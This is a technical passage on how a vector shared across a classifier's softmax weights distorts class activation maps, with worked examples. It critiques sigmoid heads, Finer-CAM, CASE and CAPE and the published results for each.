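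Once m is no longer zero, it changes the gradient for the hidden features and pushes their average in the direction opposite to m, which speeds up the drift. Liu and colleagues derive exponential growth for both averages under idealised assumptions about the geometry of the features. In training, the growth ended in sudden jumps in the loss, which occurred in all 20 CIFAR-10 runs with four of the network designs, but not with a fifth, ResNet18, which learned too fast for the feedback to build up.

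The explanation was tested by subtracting the average of the logit gradients before each update, so that they summed to zero again. The jumps disappeared. Training still used Adam, so its unequal step sizes alone were not enough to cause the jumps. But m may still have moved, because Adam rescales the gradients after the correction.

The jumps occurred when the network processed all the training images at every step. With batches of 256 images, one network had no jumps even after a million steps. However, about half of the images reached a loss of exactly zero, and the features and logits still grew quickly. Subtracting m slowed that growth. Weight decay usually prevents the problem by keeping the logits too small for this kind of rounding, so the problem matters mainly in long training runs without weight decay.

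### Checking a trained network

Anyone with access to the weights can compute m by averaging the rows of the weight matrix, which is more reliable than guessing it from how the model was trained. Dividing the length of m by the average length of a row gives the ratio that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured.

The ratio also gives a rough estimate of how many weights change sign when the analyst centers them. If the entries of m and of the centered weights behave as if independent and normally distributed, the expected share of weights that change sign is arctan(r)/π, where r is the typical size of an entry of m divided by that of a centered weight. The table applies this formula to several cases, assuming all class weight vectors in a network have the same length.

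| Network | Length of m relative to a class weight vector | Signs that centering changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, before training | 0.32 | 10% |
| 1,000 classes, before training | 0.03 | 1% |
| ImageNet recipe, before the first rate cut | 10⁻⁸ | almost none |
| Language models with Adam, lowest ratio | 0.40 | 13% |
| Language models with Adam, highest ratio | 0.82 | 31% |

The ImageNet row uses the length of a class weight vector at the start of training. The row is calculated rather than measured, so it is worth checking on the actual network.

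Even when m is short relative to the class vectors, it can greatly shift the weights on a few features. With 512 features, a typical weight is about 4.4% of the length of its vector. If m is 3% as long as a class vector but lies entirely along one feature, it shifts every class's weight on that feature by about two thirds of a typical weight. An analyst who plans to interpret particular features should look at the individual entries of m as well as its length. Subtracting m takes one line of code and changes no predictions, so there is little reason to use the raw weights when they give a different picture from the centered ones.

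When the two versions agree, each raw weight is already an average of pairwise differences between classes, so it doesn't describe a single class. For example, the raw weight for "teapot" on a dog feature can be negative merely because the label set contains many dog breeds.

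## Class activation maps drawn from one class's weights

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of a photograph led a network to a particular class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM takes its weights from a single row of the softmax layer, so adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the heatmap.

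### From feature maps to a heatmap

The last convolutional layer of an image network divides the photograph into a coarse grid and computes a value for every feature at every position. The grid of values for one feature is its feature map. One feature map might have high values wherever the photograph shows fur. Most of the networks that Zhou and colleagues built have 1,024 feature maps, each with 14 × 14 positions.

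Let F_i(r) be the value of feature i at position r, and let R be the number of positions. The network first averages each feature map over the whole photograph, which gives one number per feature:

x_i = (1/R) Σ_r F_i(r).

The softmax layer then weights these averages to get the logits. Since averaging and weighting are both linear, their order doesn't matter. The heatmap for class k applies the weights first, at each position separately:

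M_k(r) = Σ_i w_ki F_i(r).

Here w_ki is class k's weight on feature i. The average of M_k over all positions is w_k·x, so the map divides the logit, excluding the bias, among the positions. Zhou and colleagues set the biases to zero, which they say hardly affects accuracy, and enlarge the map to the size of the photograph.

Class activation maps (CAMs) can also be used to locate objects. The method keeps the positions whose value exceeds 20% of the maximum and draws a box around the largest connected region. For 37.1% of the ImageNet test photographs, none of the best CAM network's five guesses had both the right class and a good box. An older network trained on hand-drawn boxes failed on 34.2%. The CAM networks were trained only on class labels, so the maps clearly contain information about where objects are.

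Zhou and colleagues call w_ki the importance of feature i for class k, and M_k(r) the importance of position r. This applies the detector reading to positions in a photograph.

Grad-CAM, a later variant, replaces w_ki with the average gradient of the logit with respect to feature map i, so it also works when a network has several layers after its feature maps. When only averaging and one linear layer follow the feature maps, this gradient equals w_ki/R, so the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by the constant R. Many programs then set the map's negative values to zero.

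### What a shared vector adds to the map

Adding v to every class's weights changes the map of class k to

Σ_i (w_ki + v_i) F_i(r) = M_k(r) + Σ_i v_i F_i(r).

The extra term is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels its average over the positions, v·x. The probabilities stay the same even though the heatmap changes.

The classifier for cat, lynx and truck is given a photograph of a lynx beside a parked truck. The four grid positions cover the lynx's head, its body, a wheel of the truck and the sky. In that order, the fur map is (3, 5, 0, 0), the wheel map is (0, 0, 4, 0) and the tuft map is (8, 0, 0, 0). Their averages are 2, 1 and 2, which give logits of 2 for cat, 4 for lynx and 0 for truck. The probability of lynx is 0.87 with each set of weights in the table.

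| Change to every class's weights | Lynx weights (fur, wheels, tufts) | Head | Body | Wheel | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 2) | 22 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 10 to the wheel weight | (2, 10, 2) | 22 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 from the fur weight | (−1, 0, 2) | 13 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the average weights | (2/3, −2/3, 4/3) | 12.7 | 3.3 | −2.7 | 0 |

Adding 10 to the wheel weights makes the truck's wheel the hottest part of the lynx map. Subtracting 3 from the fur weights makes the map's values negative over the lynx's body. A program that sets negative values to zero would leave the body dark, and the 20% rule would draw a box around only the head.

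To turn the map of one photograph into a chosen pattern, a shared vector v must satisfy 196 linear equations, one per position, in its 1,024 entries, one per feature. If the feature vectors at the 196 positions are linearly independent, a solution exists for any pattern, including a written word. The same v would add different patterns to other photographs. Neighbouring positions often have similar feature values, so some patterns might need a very large v.

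Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. They shifted every logit by ten times the sum of all feature values at the top left position. The probabilities didn't change, but the Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top left corner, and the map for "maze" moved there too. Maps that used the gradient of the probability instead of the logit didn't change.

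Their change required an extra connection in the network. A CAM network applies the same weights at every position, so a shared vector can't pick out the same corner in every photograph. But in both cases the heatmap includes a term that doesn't affect the classification.

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured the effect of an actual vector shared across the class weights. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and used layer-wise relevance propagation to pass one class's score back through the network to the pixels. They then measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the photograph of that class. For the class "bighorn", the share was 65.7% with one softmax layer and 11.9% with another that made identical predictions.

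These demonstrations use deliberately chosen changes. In an ordinary trained network, the size of the unwanted term depends on the optimizer and weight decay, and may be close to zero.

### A second output layer for the heatmaps

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) name two distortions in heatmaps based on softmax weights and propose taking the heatmaps from a sigmoid head instead. In an "additive logit shift", every class's weight on a feature rises by the same amount, which brightens the map wherever that feature is strong. In a "sign collapse", subtracting a large constant from all weights makes positive contributions negative, so highlighted regions disappear.

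Both distortions come from adding the same vector v to every class's weights. For an additive logit shift, v has one non-zero entry, and for a sign collapse, all its entries are the same negative number. Oh and Noh attribute the sign collapse to the softmax using only the relative order of the logits, but the softmax also uses the size of the gaps between them, so two classes' weights can still be compared.

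Oh and Noh start with a trained classifier and add a copy of its output layers with new weights and sigmoid outputs. They freeze the rest of the network, including the softmax head, and train only the copy. For an image of class t, the loss is

−(1 − 1/K) log q_t − (1/K) Σ_{j≠t} log(1 − q_j),

where q_j is the sigmoid probability of class j. With 1,000 classes, the one "yes" counts 999 times as much as each "no". Without this weighting, the many "no" answers would dominate the loss.

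The softmax head predicts the class. To explain that prediction, the program takes the class's weights from the sigmoid head, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest with the feature maps. Classification accuracy cannot change, because the softmax head still makes every prediction. In ResNet-50, the sigmoid head adds 8% to the number of parameters and 18% to the time per image.

Setting negative weights to zero is different from setting negative map values to zero. With lynx weights of (−1, 0, 2), the map value at the head is −3 + 16 = 13. Setting negative map values to zero leaves it at 13, but setting the negative fur weight to zero before computing the map raises it to 16.

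### Mixed results

Oh and Noh tested the heatmaps in two ways. First, they multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell, using photographs of 200 bird species from CUB and 196 car models from Stanford Cars. A small average drop suggests that the heatmap kept the parts the prediction depends on. Second, they drew boxes on ImageNet photographs and measured top-1 localization, the percentage of photographs for which the network predicts the right class and the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area.

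| Measure | Network and method | Softmax head | Sigmoid head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, CUB (lower is better) | ResNet-50, CAM | 44.17 | 13.86 |
| Average drop, Stanford Cars (lower is better) | ResNet-50, CAM | 48.86 | 3.77 |
| | VGG-16, CAM | 31.45 | 43.58 |
| Top-1 localization, ImageNet (higher is better) | ResNet-50, CAM | 47.69 | 49.44 |
| | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 41.14 | 40.34 |
| | VGG-16, CAM | 43.13 | 43.14 |
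| | VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37.04 | 44.68 |
| | InceptionV3, CAM | 42.16 | 44.11 |
| | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM | 34.57 | 33.72 |

The average drop improved in 17 of 20 comparisons across two networks, two data sets and five heatmap methods. Oh and Noh acknowledge minor reversals for two of the methods, but their summary leaves out the 12-point rise in average drop for VGG-16 on cars.

The average drop also favours wide heatmaps. A map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the photograph intact and get a perfect score of zero without explaining anything. Setting negative weights to zero tends to widen a map, so part of the improvement may come from covering more of the photograph. A second measure is the percentage of photographs whose masked version gets a higher probability than the original, which is harder to improve by widening the map. With ResNet-50 and CAM, this percentage rose from 4.32%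 to 40.62% on cars, but only from 14.76% to 18.42% on birds.

The two ImageNet results for ResNet-50 are puzzling because CAM and Grad-CAM should produce the same map, up to a constant, for a network with only averaging and one linear layer after its feature maps. But the softmax classifiers behind the two results had accuracies of 73.89% and 69.01%, so they were different trained networks. Oh and Noh also trained the two sigmoid heads with different learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.005. Whether the sigmoid head helps or hurts may therefore depend as much on training details as on the heatmap method.

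### What changed besides the invariance

A sigmoid head lacks softmax's shift invariance, so Oh and Noh credit it with restoring the size and sign of each feature's contribution. But their method also changes the loss, retrains the weights and discards the negative weights. Any of these changes could improve a heatmap even if the original softmax weights contained no vector shared across classes.

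Their own tests show how much depends on discarding the negative weights. The table gives top-1 localization on ImageNet with CAM.

| Weights used for the map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, all weights | 43.13 | 47.69 |
| Sigmoid, all weights | 40.12 | 39.82 |
| Sigmoid, negative weights set to zero | 43.14 | 49.44 |

With its negative weights kept, the sigmoid head does worse than the softmax head on both networks, by almost 8 points on ResNet-50. Removing the invariance did not improve localization in either case. The table does not include softmax weights with the negative ones set to zero, so it doesn't show whether the sigmoid head is needed.

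In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), Bae, Noh and Kim set negative weights to zero in softmax classifiers, without retraining. With VGG-16, this raised top-1 localization from 37.05 to 44.15 on CUB and from 41.91 to 42.39 on ImageNet. The later paper used different networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that the step can help without a sigmoid head.

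Bae and colleagues also explain why discarding negative weights helps. Features with negative weights respond inside the object about as often as features with positive weights do. In their example, a feature that responds to a cat's body has a positive weight for cat and a negative one for dog. Because the two bodies look alike, the feature also responds to a dog's body and darkens it in the dog map. The weight is negative because dogs are easily confused with cats. Discarding it fills in the dog's outline but also removes evidence that the model uses to tell the two apart.

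The weighting of the loss also affects localization. When Oh and Noh weighted every "yes" and "no" equally, localization with CAM on ResNet-50 was 47.29, slightly below the softmax result. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16 it was 9.28, compared with 44.68 under the 999-to-1 weighting. None of these sigmoid heads has softmax's shift invariance, so its absence can't explain the differences between them.

Gairola and colleagues provide stronger evidence for sigmoid heads. They trained softmax and sigmoid heads on the same frozen networks and compared them on grids of photographs. On an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, switching from softmax to sigmoid raised the Grad-CAM score from 16% to 42%, with nearly the same accuracy (75.5% and 75.6%). On DINO, a network trained without labels, the score for layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 52% to 92%. But Grad-CAM did not improve consistently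 on ordinary networks trained without labels.

The grid test is better suited to detecting a shared vector than a test with bounding boxes, because the shared term can highlight photographs of the wrong classes. Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that softmax heads score lower because of the shift invariance. But their comparison also changes the loss, so the pairwise differences between class weight vectors can change along with the shared vector.

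### The class's map minus the average map

The shared vector can be removed without any training. Let M̄ be the average of the maps of all K classes. Then

M_k(r) − M̄(r) = Σ_i (w_ki − m_i) F_i(r),

where m is the average class weight vector. This is the map for the mean-centered weights, so a shared vector drops out of it. In practice, an analyst subtracts m from the weights of class k and draws the map as usual. The average of the resulting map is the centered logit, apart from the biases.

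For the lynx photograph, the mean-centered cat map is −3.3 at the head, 3.3 at the body and −2.7 at the wheel. The lynx map has the same values at the body and the wheel but 12.7 at the head, so the two maps differ only there. The truck map is −9.3 at the head, −6.7 at the body and 5.3 at the wheel. The three maps sum to zero at every position, apart from rounding.

Neither Oh and Noh nor Bae and colleagues report results for mean-centered softmax weights, a baseline that would separate the effects their published comparisons combine. The original and centered softmax maps come from classifiers with identical predictions, so any difference in their scores would come from the shared vector. Comparing the centered softmax map with the sigmoid map would show the effect of the new loss and the retraining. Setting negative weights to zero in both heads, after centering, would keep that step from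 biasing the comparison.

If weight decay had brought the average weight vector m close to zero, centering would hardly change the softmax map, and the sigmoid head's gain would need another explanation. Computing m for the networks in the experiments would quickly show whether this is the case.

*Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019) reports that the maps of the least likely classes highlight the background or suppress the object. Mean-centered weights would help explain this. They make the maps of all classes add up to zero at every position, so high values for the likely classes on the object require low values there for other classes. An unlikely class's map therefore gives little information about the features the model uses to recognize that class.

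Mean-centering a class activation map does not necessarily give better bounding boxes. If a classifier of 200 bird species gives a feather feature the same weight for every species, centering sets that weight to zero. The map then highlights only the marks that distinguish a species and leaves out the plumage common to all birds. An engineer could get better boxes by adding the same vector, one that responds to birds in general, to every class's weights. This would highlight the whole bird in every map without changing any prediction. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore have very different localization scores, which measure how well the map covers the object.

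### What sigmoid weights are relative to

Although its predictions can fix a sigmoid head's weights completely, the weights still depend on which classes supply the "no" examples. The first training step shows how. Suppose that all weights and biases start at zero and all classes are equally common. Let μ_k be the average feature vector of class k, and μ̄ the average over all classes. A gradient step on the whole data set moves the softmax weights of class k in proportion to

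(1/K)(μ_k − μ̄).

For the sigmoid head with the loss of Oh and Noh, every q_k starts at one half. Images of class k make up 1/K of the data and have a loss weight of 1 − 1/K, while images of each other class also make up 1/K of the data but have a loss weight of 1/K. The step is therefore proportional to

(1/2K) [(1 − 1/K) μ_k − (1/K) Σ_{j≠k} μ_j] = (1/2K)(μ_k − μ̄).

This is the softmax step, apart from a factor of two. In the cat, lynx and truck data, both heads move the cat's weights in the direction of the mean-centered cat vector, (2/3, −2/3, −2/3). Leaving out the lynx class would change that direction for both heads. The two heads diverge in later steps.

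If each "yes" and "no" counts equally, the first sigmoid step is instead proportional to μ_k − Σ_{j≠k} μ_j. For cat this gives (0, −2, −2), so the fur weight doesn't change. With 1,000 classes and features that are never negative, the sum over the other 999 classes would make nearly every weight negative, and a program that discards negative weights would draw very little. This may partly explain why equal weighting worked so badly for Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

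Later steps can partly undo this effect. With enough data and training, reweighting the "yes" answers would change only the biases if a linear score could exactly match the true odds of each yes-or-no question. A linear score can't do that here, because the "no" examples for cat are a mixture of lynxes and trucks. The final sigmoid weights can therefore still depend on what the other classes are and how heavily the loss counts them.

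## Heatmaps that compare a class with its look-alikes

The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows heatmaps for both classes on a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak. The two maps are nearly identical and mainly highlight the body. A blue body raises the logits of both classes, so it doesn't help the classifier choose between them.

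Subtracting the average map of all classes would not separate these two birds. Suppose the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala each have a weight of 5 on a blue-body feature, and the other 523 bird classes have a weight of 0. The average weight is about 0.02, so both classes keep 4.98 after centering. Both centered maps correctly highlight the body, because blue distinguishes each bird from the 523 others. The body disappears only if the map uses the difference between the two classes' weights.

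*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of heatmap methods, recommends this kind of comparison for similar classes. The comparison changes the question from why the model predicted a class to why it predicted that class rather than the closest alternative.

### Subtracting part of a rival's weights

To draw the map for class c, Finer-CAM replaces the weight vector w_c with

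w_c − γw_d,

where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary map, and with γ = 1 it is the map of the pairwise difference. By default, γ is 0.6 and the program averages the results for the three most similar classes before setting negative values to zero. It needs the rival's weights but no picture of the rival.

Adding a shared vector v to every class's weights gives

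(w_c + v) − γ(w_d + v) = (w_c − γw_d) + (1 − γ)v.

At the default setting, 40% of the shared vector remains in the map. Averaging over three rivals doesn't reduce this, since each comparison leaves the same 0.4v. A sum of class weight vectors with fixed multipliers is shift-invariant only if the multipliers add up to zero. Here they are 1 and −γ, so the map is shift-invariant only if γ is 1.

The photograph of a lynx beside a parked truck shows the effect. The table compares lynx with cat and gives the map's values at the lynx's head, its body and the truck's wheel, before negative values are set to zero.

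| Change to every class's weights | γ = 0 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22, 10, 0 | 18.4, 4, 0 | 16, 0, 0 |
| Add 10 to the wheel weight | 22, 10, 40 | 18.4, 4, 16 | 16, 0, 0 |
| Subtract 3 from the fur weight | 13, −5, 0 | 14.8, −2, 0 | 16, 0, 0 |

With γ = 0.6, the heatmap can highlight the wheel almost as strongly as the lynx's head, even though the classifiers in all three rows make identical predictions. The supplement to *Finer-CAM* also shows maps with γ = 2, which include the shared vector at full strength but with the opposite sign.

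Some analysts may want a value of γ below 1, because it keeps more of the animal in the picture. The formula can be rewritten as

w_c − γw_d = γ(w_c − w_d) + (1 − γ)w_c,

so the default map is 60% pairwise difference and 40% ordinary class map. Replacing w_c in the last term with the mean-centered vector w_c − m keeps the mixture and removes the shared vector. In the lynx photograph, the values are then 14.7, 1.3 and −1.1 in every row of the table.

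Zhang and colleagues subtract the weights before setting negative values to zero. They found that subtracting two finished heatmaps gave noisier results. Subtracting finished heatmaps also makes the result depend on the shared vector again. After the change to the fur weights, the lynx map is 13 at the head and the cat map is −3. Setting the −3 to zero before subtracting gives a difference of 13 instead of 16.

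The Score-CAM version of Finer-CAM has a similar problem even with γ = 1. Score-CAM hides the parts of a photograph where a feature is inactive and measures how far the class's logit rises above its value for a blank image. Zhang and colleagues subtract the rival's logit for the masked photograph, but not its logit for the blank image. A shared vector v therefore still adds −v·x₀ to the importance of every feature map, where x₀ holds the blank image's features. Subtracting the change in the rival's logit, instead of the logit itself, would fix this.

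### What the masking tests measured

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels matter to the choice between look-alikes. They masked the hottest pixels and computed the relative confidence drop,

(p_c − p_c*) − (p_d − p_d*),

where d is the most similar class and the stars mark probabilities after masking. This is the amount by which the gap between the two classes shrinks. If masking changes the probabilities from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.45 and 0.40, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05, and the relative drop is 0.25.

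They also measured localization, the share of the heat that falls inside a box around the object. The main tests used a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Birds-525 is a collection of photographs of 525 bird species. The table shows some of the results, and higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Data set | Grad-CAM | With Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
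| Relative drop, top 5% of pixels masked | Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| Relative drop, top 10% of pixels masked | Birds-525 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| Relative drop, top 5% of pixels masked | CUB | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Localization | CUB | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Localization | Stanford Cars | 0.561 | 0.565 |

Finer-CAM's gains are small but consistent. It raised the relative drop at 5% in 29 of 30 comparisons across five data sets, three heatmap methods and two underlying networks. It made almost no difference to an older measure that tracks only the target's probability as more of the picture disappears. Zhang and colleagues argue that this measure ignores the similar classes, which is a fair reason to prefer the relative drop for this purpose.

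The localization results are weaker evidence about fine details, because the box surrounds the whole bird and heat on the breast counts as much as heat on the wing. A higher score means only that less heat falls on the background.

The shared vector could also account for part of the improvement. Raising γ from 0 to 0.6 reduces the evidence that the classes really share, but it also reduces v by 60%. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers with Adam, which can move the average weight vector, and none of their baselines uses mean-centered weights. A centered Grad-CAM baseline would show how much of the gain comes from the comparison with look-alikes.

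For γ between 0 and 1 on Birds-525, the relative drop peaked at 0.8 and fell only slightly above that. An analyst can therefore set γ = 1, which removes the shared vector completely, and do almost as well on this measure.

### Similar weights or a shared vector?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the identical maps to the cosine similarity between class weight vectors. They sorted each class's similarities to the other classes and averaged the sorted lists. Most similarities were low, but a typical class had a few close neighbours.

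The cosine similarity between two class weight vectors can change when the same vector is added to both. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from both original vectors gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a similarity of −1. The difference between the vectors is (1, −1) each time, so a two-class softmax makes the same predictions with any of these pairs as its weights.

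Adding a shared vector to every class's weights can also change which class looks most similar. In the original cat, lynx and truck weights, the cat has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the lynx and 0 to the truck. Subtracting 3 from every class's fur weight changes these to 0.45 and 0.83, so an analyst who used cosine similarity to find the cat's closest rival would pick the truck.

The distance between two weight vectors is safer because it depends only on their difference. It is 2 between cat and lynx and 2.83 between cat and truck, regardless of the shared vector. Centering the weight vectors before computing the cosine also removes the effect of the shared vector. The cosine is then 0 for cat and lynx and −0.58 for cat and truck, but these values depend on the label set. Ranking rival classes by their predicted probability on the photograph, or by how often the model confuses them with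 the target, avoids the problem.

### Removing the direction shared with confusable classes

For each target class, *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) uses as rivals the three classes that the model most often confuses with it on validation images. It averages the gradients of the rivals' logits and removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the direction of that average.

If only averaging and one linear layer follow the feature maps, the gradients are proportional to the class weights. With a for the average weight vector of the rivals, the method uses

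w_c − [(w_c·a) / (a·a)] a.

This resembles Finer-CAM with γ computed from the weights, but it is not shift-invariant. After the shift, the target's vector is w_c + v, which equals (w_c − a) + (a + v). The projection removes the second bracket and any part of w_c − a that lies along a + v. The shared vector v therefore adds nothing to the map directly, but it determines which part of the difference w_c − a the projection removes.

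When cat is the lynx's only rival, the projection with the original weights gives (0, 0, 2), the same as the pairwise difference. Adding 10 to every wheel weight does not change this. But adding 2 to every tuft weight changes the lynx vector to (2, 0, 4) and the cat vector to (2, 0, 2), and the projection then gives (−1, 0, 1). The heatmap value falls from 16 to 5 at the lynx's head and from 0 to −5 at its body. If every fur weight is also reduced by 2, the vectors become (0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 2). These point in the same direction, so the projection gives (0, 0, 0) and the heatmap is blank, although the classifier still gives lynx a probability of 0.87.

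Williamson and colleagues checked for nearly blank results by dividing the length of the remaining gradient by the length of the original. They found no ratio below 10⁻⁴ in 4,774 maps, which rules out nearly blank results in their networks but not smaller distortions. A shared vector in a random direction would do little harm, because two random directions in a space of 2,048 features are almost perpendicular. But the average vector in a trained network need not point in a random direction. Subtracting a from w_c instead of projecting would avoid this possible distortion.

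Their main test compared the maps for the two most probable classes on the same photograph. They measured what share of the hottest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common and tested whether the median share was below 50%. It was significantly below 50% for CASE on all four ImageNet networks, but for Grad-CAM only on DenseNet-201. Even there, Grad-CAM failed the test when they took the feature maps from the network's final normalization layer.

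High overlap can come from evidence that two classes share or from a large shared vector, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes. Low overlap also comes partly from the comparison itself. The vectors w_c − w_d and w_d − w_c are negatives of each other, so once negative values become zero, their maps cannot overlap, even in a network with random weights.

The other test therefore matters more. Williamson and colleagues masked the hottest 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. CASE did about as well as the other methods on most networks, but on VGG-19 its average fall was 0.132, significantly smaller than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. They also say that Grad-CAM++ did better than CASE on VGG-19, but they report a fall of only 0.102 for it. They suggest that removing evidence common to several classes can lower confidence more than removing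 the details that distinguish those classes.

### A classifier in which the shared vector matters

Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) begin *CAPE* with Siberian Huskies and Alaskan Malamutes, two dog breeds with similar heatmaps. They object that the two maps can't be compared, because programs stretch each one to its own maximum. This objection applies only to the finished heatmaps. Before any stretching or clipping, the difference M_c(r) − M_d(r) is shift-invariant, and its average over all positions is the log-odds of the two breeds, apart from the biases. *CAPE* goes further and changes the classifier so that it divides the probabilities themselves among the positions.

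Let F(r) be the list of feature values at position r. Instead of averaging these values before the softmax, CAPE applies the softmax at each position:

q_c(r) = exp(w_c·F(r) + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j·F(r) + b_j).

It then gives each position a weight that depends on the class-average map, which comes from the average weight vector m:

s(r) = exp(m·F(r)) / Σ_t exp(m·F(t)),

where t runs over all positions. The predicted probability of class c is the sum of s(r)q_c(r), so the values in the heatmap add up to the prediction. (These formulas leave out a temperature, a single learned number that controls how sharp the probabilities are.) For one photograph of a husky, CAPE gave 12.8% to husky and 10.9% to malamute. The five positions most in favour of each breed together accounted for 1.1 of the 1.9 percentage points between them.

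Adding v to every class's weights leaves each q_c(r) unchanged, since v·F(r) is the same for all classes at a given position. But it changes m to m + v, which changes each position's weight. In the lynx photograph, with the original class weights, CAPE puts 93% of the position weight on the lynx's head and predicts lynx with a probability of 0.94. If we add 10 to every class's wheel weight, almost all the position weight moves to the truck's wheel, and CAPE predicts truck with a probability above 0.99. The same addition would not change an ordinary softmax classifier's prediction.

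The shared vector in CAPE tells the classifier where to look, and training can adjust it to improve the predictions. It is no longer arbitrary. (A constant added to all the biases still is, because it cancels in both formulas.)

This holds only if CAPE is trained. Chowdhury and colleagues also tried skipping the training and applying the CAPE formulas directly to an ordinary classifier's weights. Two classifiers with identical predictions could then give different CAPE predictions, because their shared vectors may differ.

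The untrained version also provides an indirect check on m. If m is zero, every position gets the same weight, so weighting by the class-average map is the same as taking a plain average over positions. On ImageNet, both gave 74.01% accuracy. This is what we would expect if weight decay had shrunk m almost to zero, as the calculation for the standard ImageNet recipe predicts. On CUB, accuracy was 80.62% with the class-average map and 79.01% with the plain average, so m was not negligible there. The matching accuracies on ImageNet don't prove that m is near zero, but computing m directly would show whether it is.

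CAPE is somewhat less accurate than an ordinary softmax head. Its best version classified 74.64% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary head, and 82.19% of CUB photographs, compared with 83.34%. The two heads also classify some photographs differently, so Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE's maps to explain the ordinary classifier. Finer-CAM and CASE leave the classifier unchanged, so they don't have this limitation.

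### What a comparison hides

Comparing two classes removes whatever they have in common from the heatmap, even if the model relies on it. The model may use a Blue Grosbeak's blue body to rule out hundreds of other species, but with the body gone from the map, a reader could conclude that the model recognises the bird by its wings alone.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much the maps of the two most probable classes overlap, dividing the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in either. They also ran the masking test that Oh and Noh used, which measures the average drop in probability. The CAPE results in the table are for versions fitted to an already trained ResNet-50.

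| Method | Overlap, ImageNet | Overlap, CUB | Average drop, CUB (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 84.4% | 75.9% | 21.2 |
| CAPE | 11.0% | 13.4% | 22.2 |
| μ-CAPE | 70.3% | 66.6% | 15.9 |

CAPE's maps overlap very little, but they leave out so much of the animal that they do slightly worse than CAM on the average drop. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore offer a second map, μ-CAPE, which restores the regions that the classes share. It uses the same trained model but adds the class-average map to the map of class c and skips the exponentials. Unlike CAPE's values, those of μ-CAPE don't add up to the prediction.

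Adding the average is the opposite of mean-centering. In an ordinary softmax classifier, it would double the arbitrary part of the map, because w_c + m changes by 2v. In a trained CAPE model, the average map shows which parts of the image the classifier uses, so there is a reason to include it.

The matching accuracies in the ImageNet column suggest that m was close to zero in that network. If so, a shared vector did not cause the 84.4% overlap between ordinary maps, and the two most probable classes must have had similar weights on the features in the photograph, even relative to the average class. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the nearly identical maps of the two blue birds.

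By contrast, the ordinary maps for "normal" and "leukaemia" overlapped by only 0.1% on a two-class data set of white blood cells, some from patients with a form of leukaemia. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that a classifier with few classes tends to discard features that don't distinguish them. A simpler explanation is that the mean-centered weight vectors of two classes are exact opposites, so if m is small, each map is nearly the negative of the other.

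### Which rival to choose

Replacing rival d with rival e changes the comparison's weights from w_c − w_d to w_c − w_e, a change of w_d − w_e. How much the map changes therefore depends on how much the two rivals' weights differ. The table gives the comparisons for the lynx photograph, all of which are shift-invariant.

| Lynx compared with | Weights (fur, wheels, tufts) | Head | Body | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
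| Cat | (0, 0, 2) | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | (2, −2, 2) | 22 | 10 | −8 |
| Cat and truck equally | (1, −1, 2) | 19 | 5 | −4 |
| Cat and truck by probability | (0.24, −0.24, 2) | 16.7 | 1.2 | −1.0 |

The lynx's body is strong evidence for lynx over truck but no evidence for lynx over cat. With K classes, averaging a class's comparisons with all the others gives its mean-centered map multiplied by K/(K − 1), which is 1.5 here. Finer-CAM averages over a few similar classes, which falls between this and a single comparison.

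The last row weights each rival by its probability on the photograph. These weights are proportional to how much a small change in each rival's logit would change the lynx's probability. A heatmap that starts from the softmax probability instead of the logit therefore makes this comparison without the analyst having to choose a rival, as the formula in *Grad-CAM++* (2017) shows and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) points out. Here the cat gets the most weight because the model gives it the highest probability among the rivals.

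In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest of an Andean Siskin, but similar species are yellow there too. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when comparing the siskin with the Patagonian Sierra Finch, the head when comparing it with the canary, and the back when comparing it with the Bananaquit.

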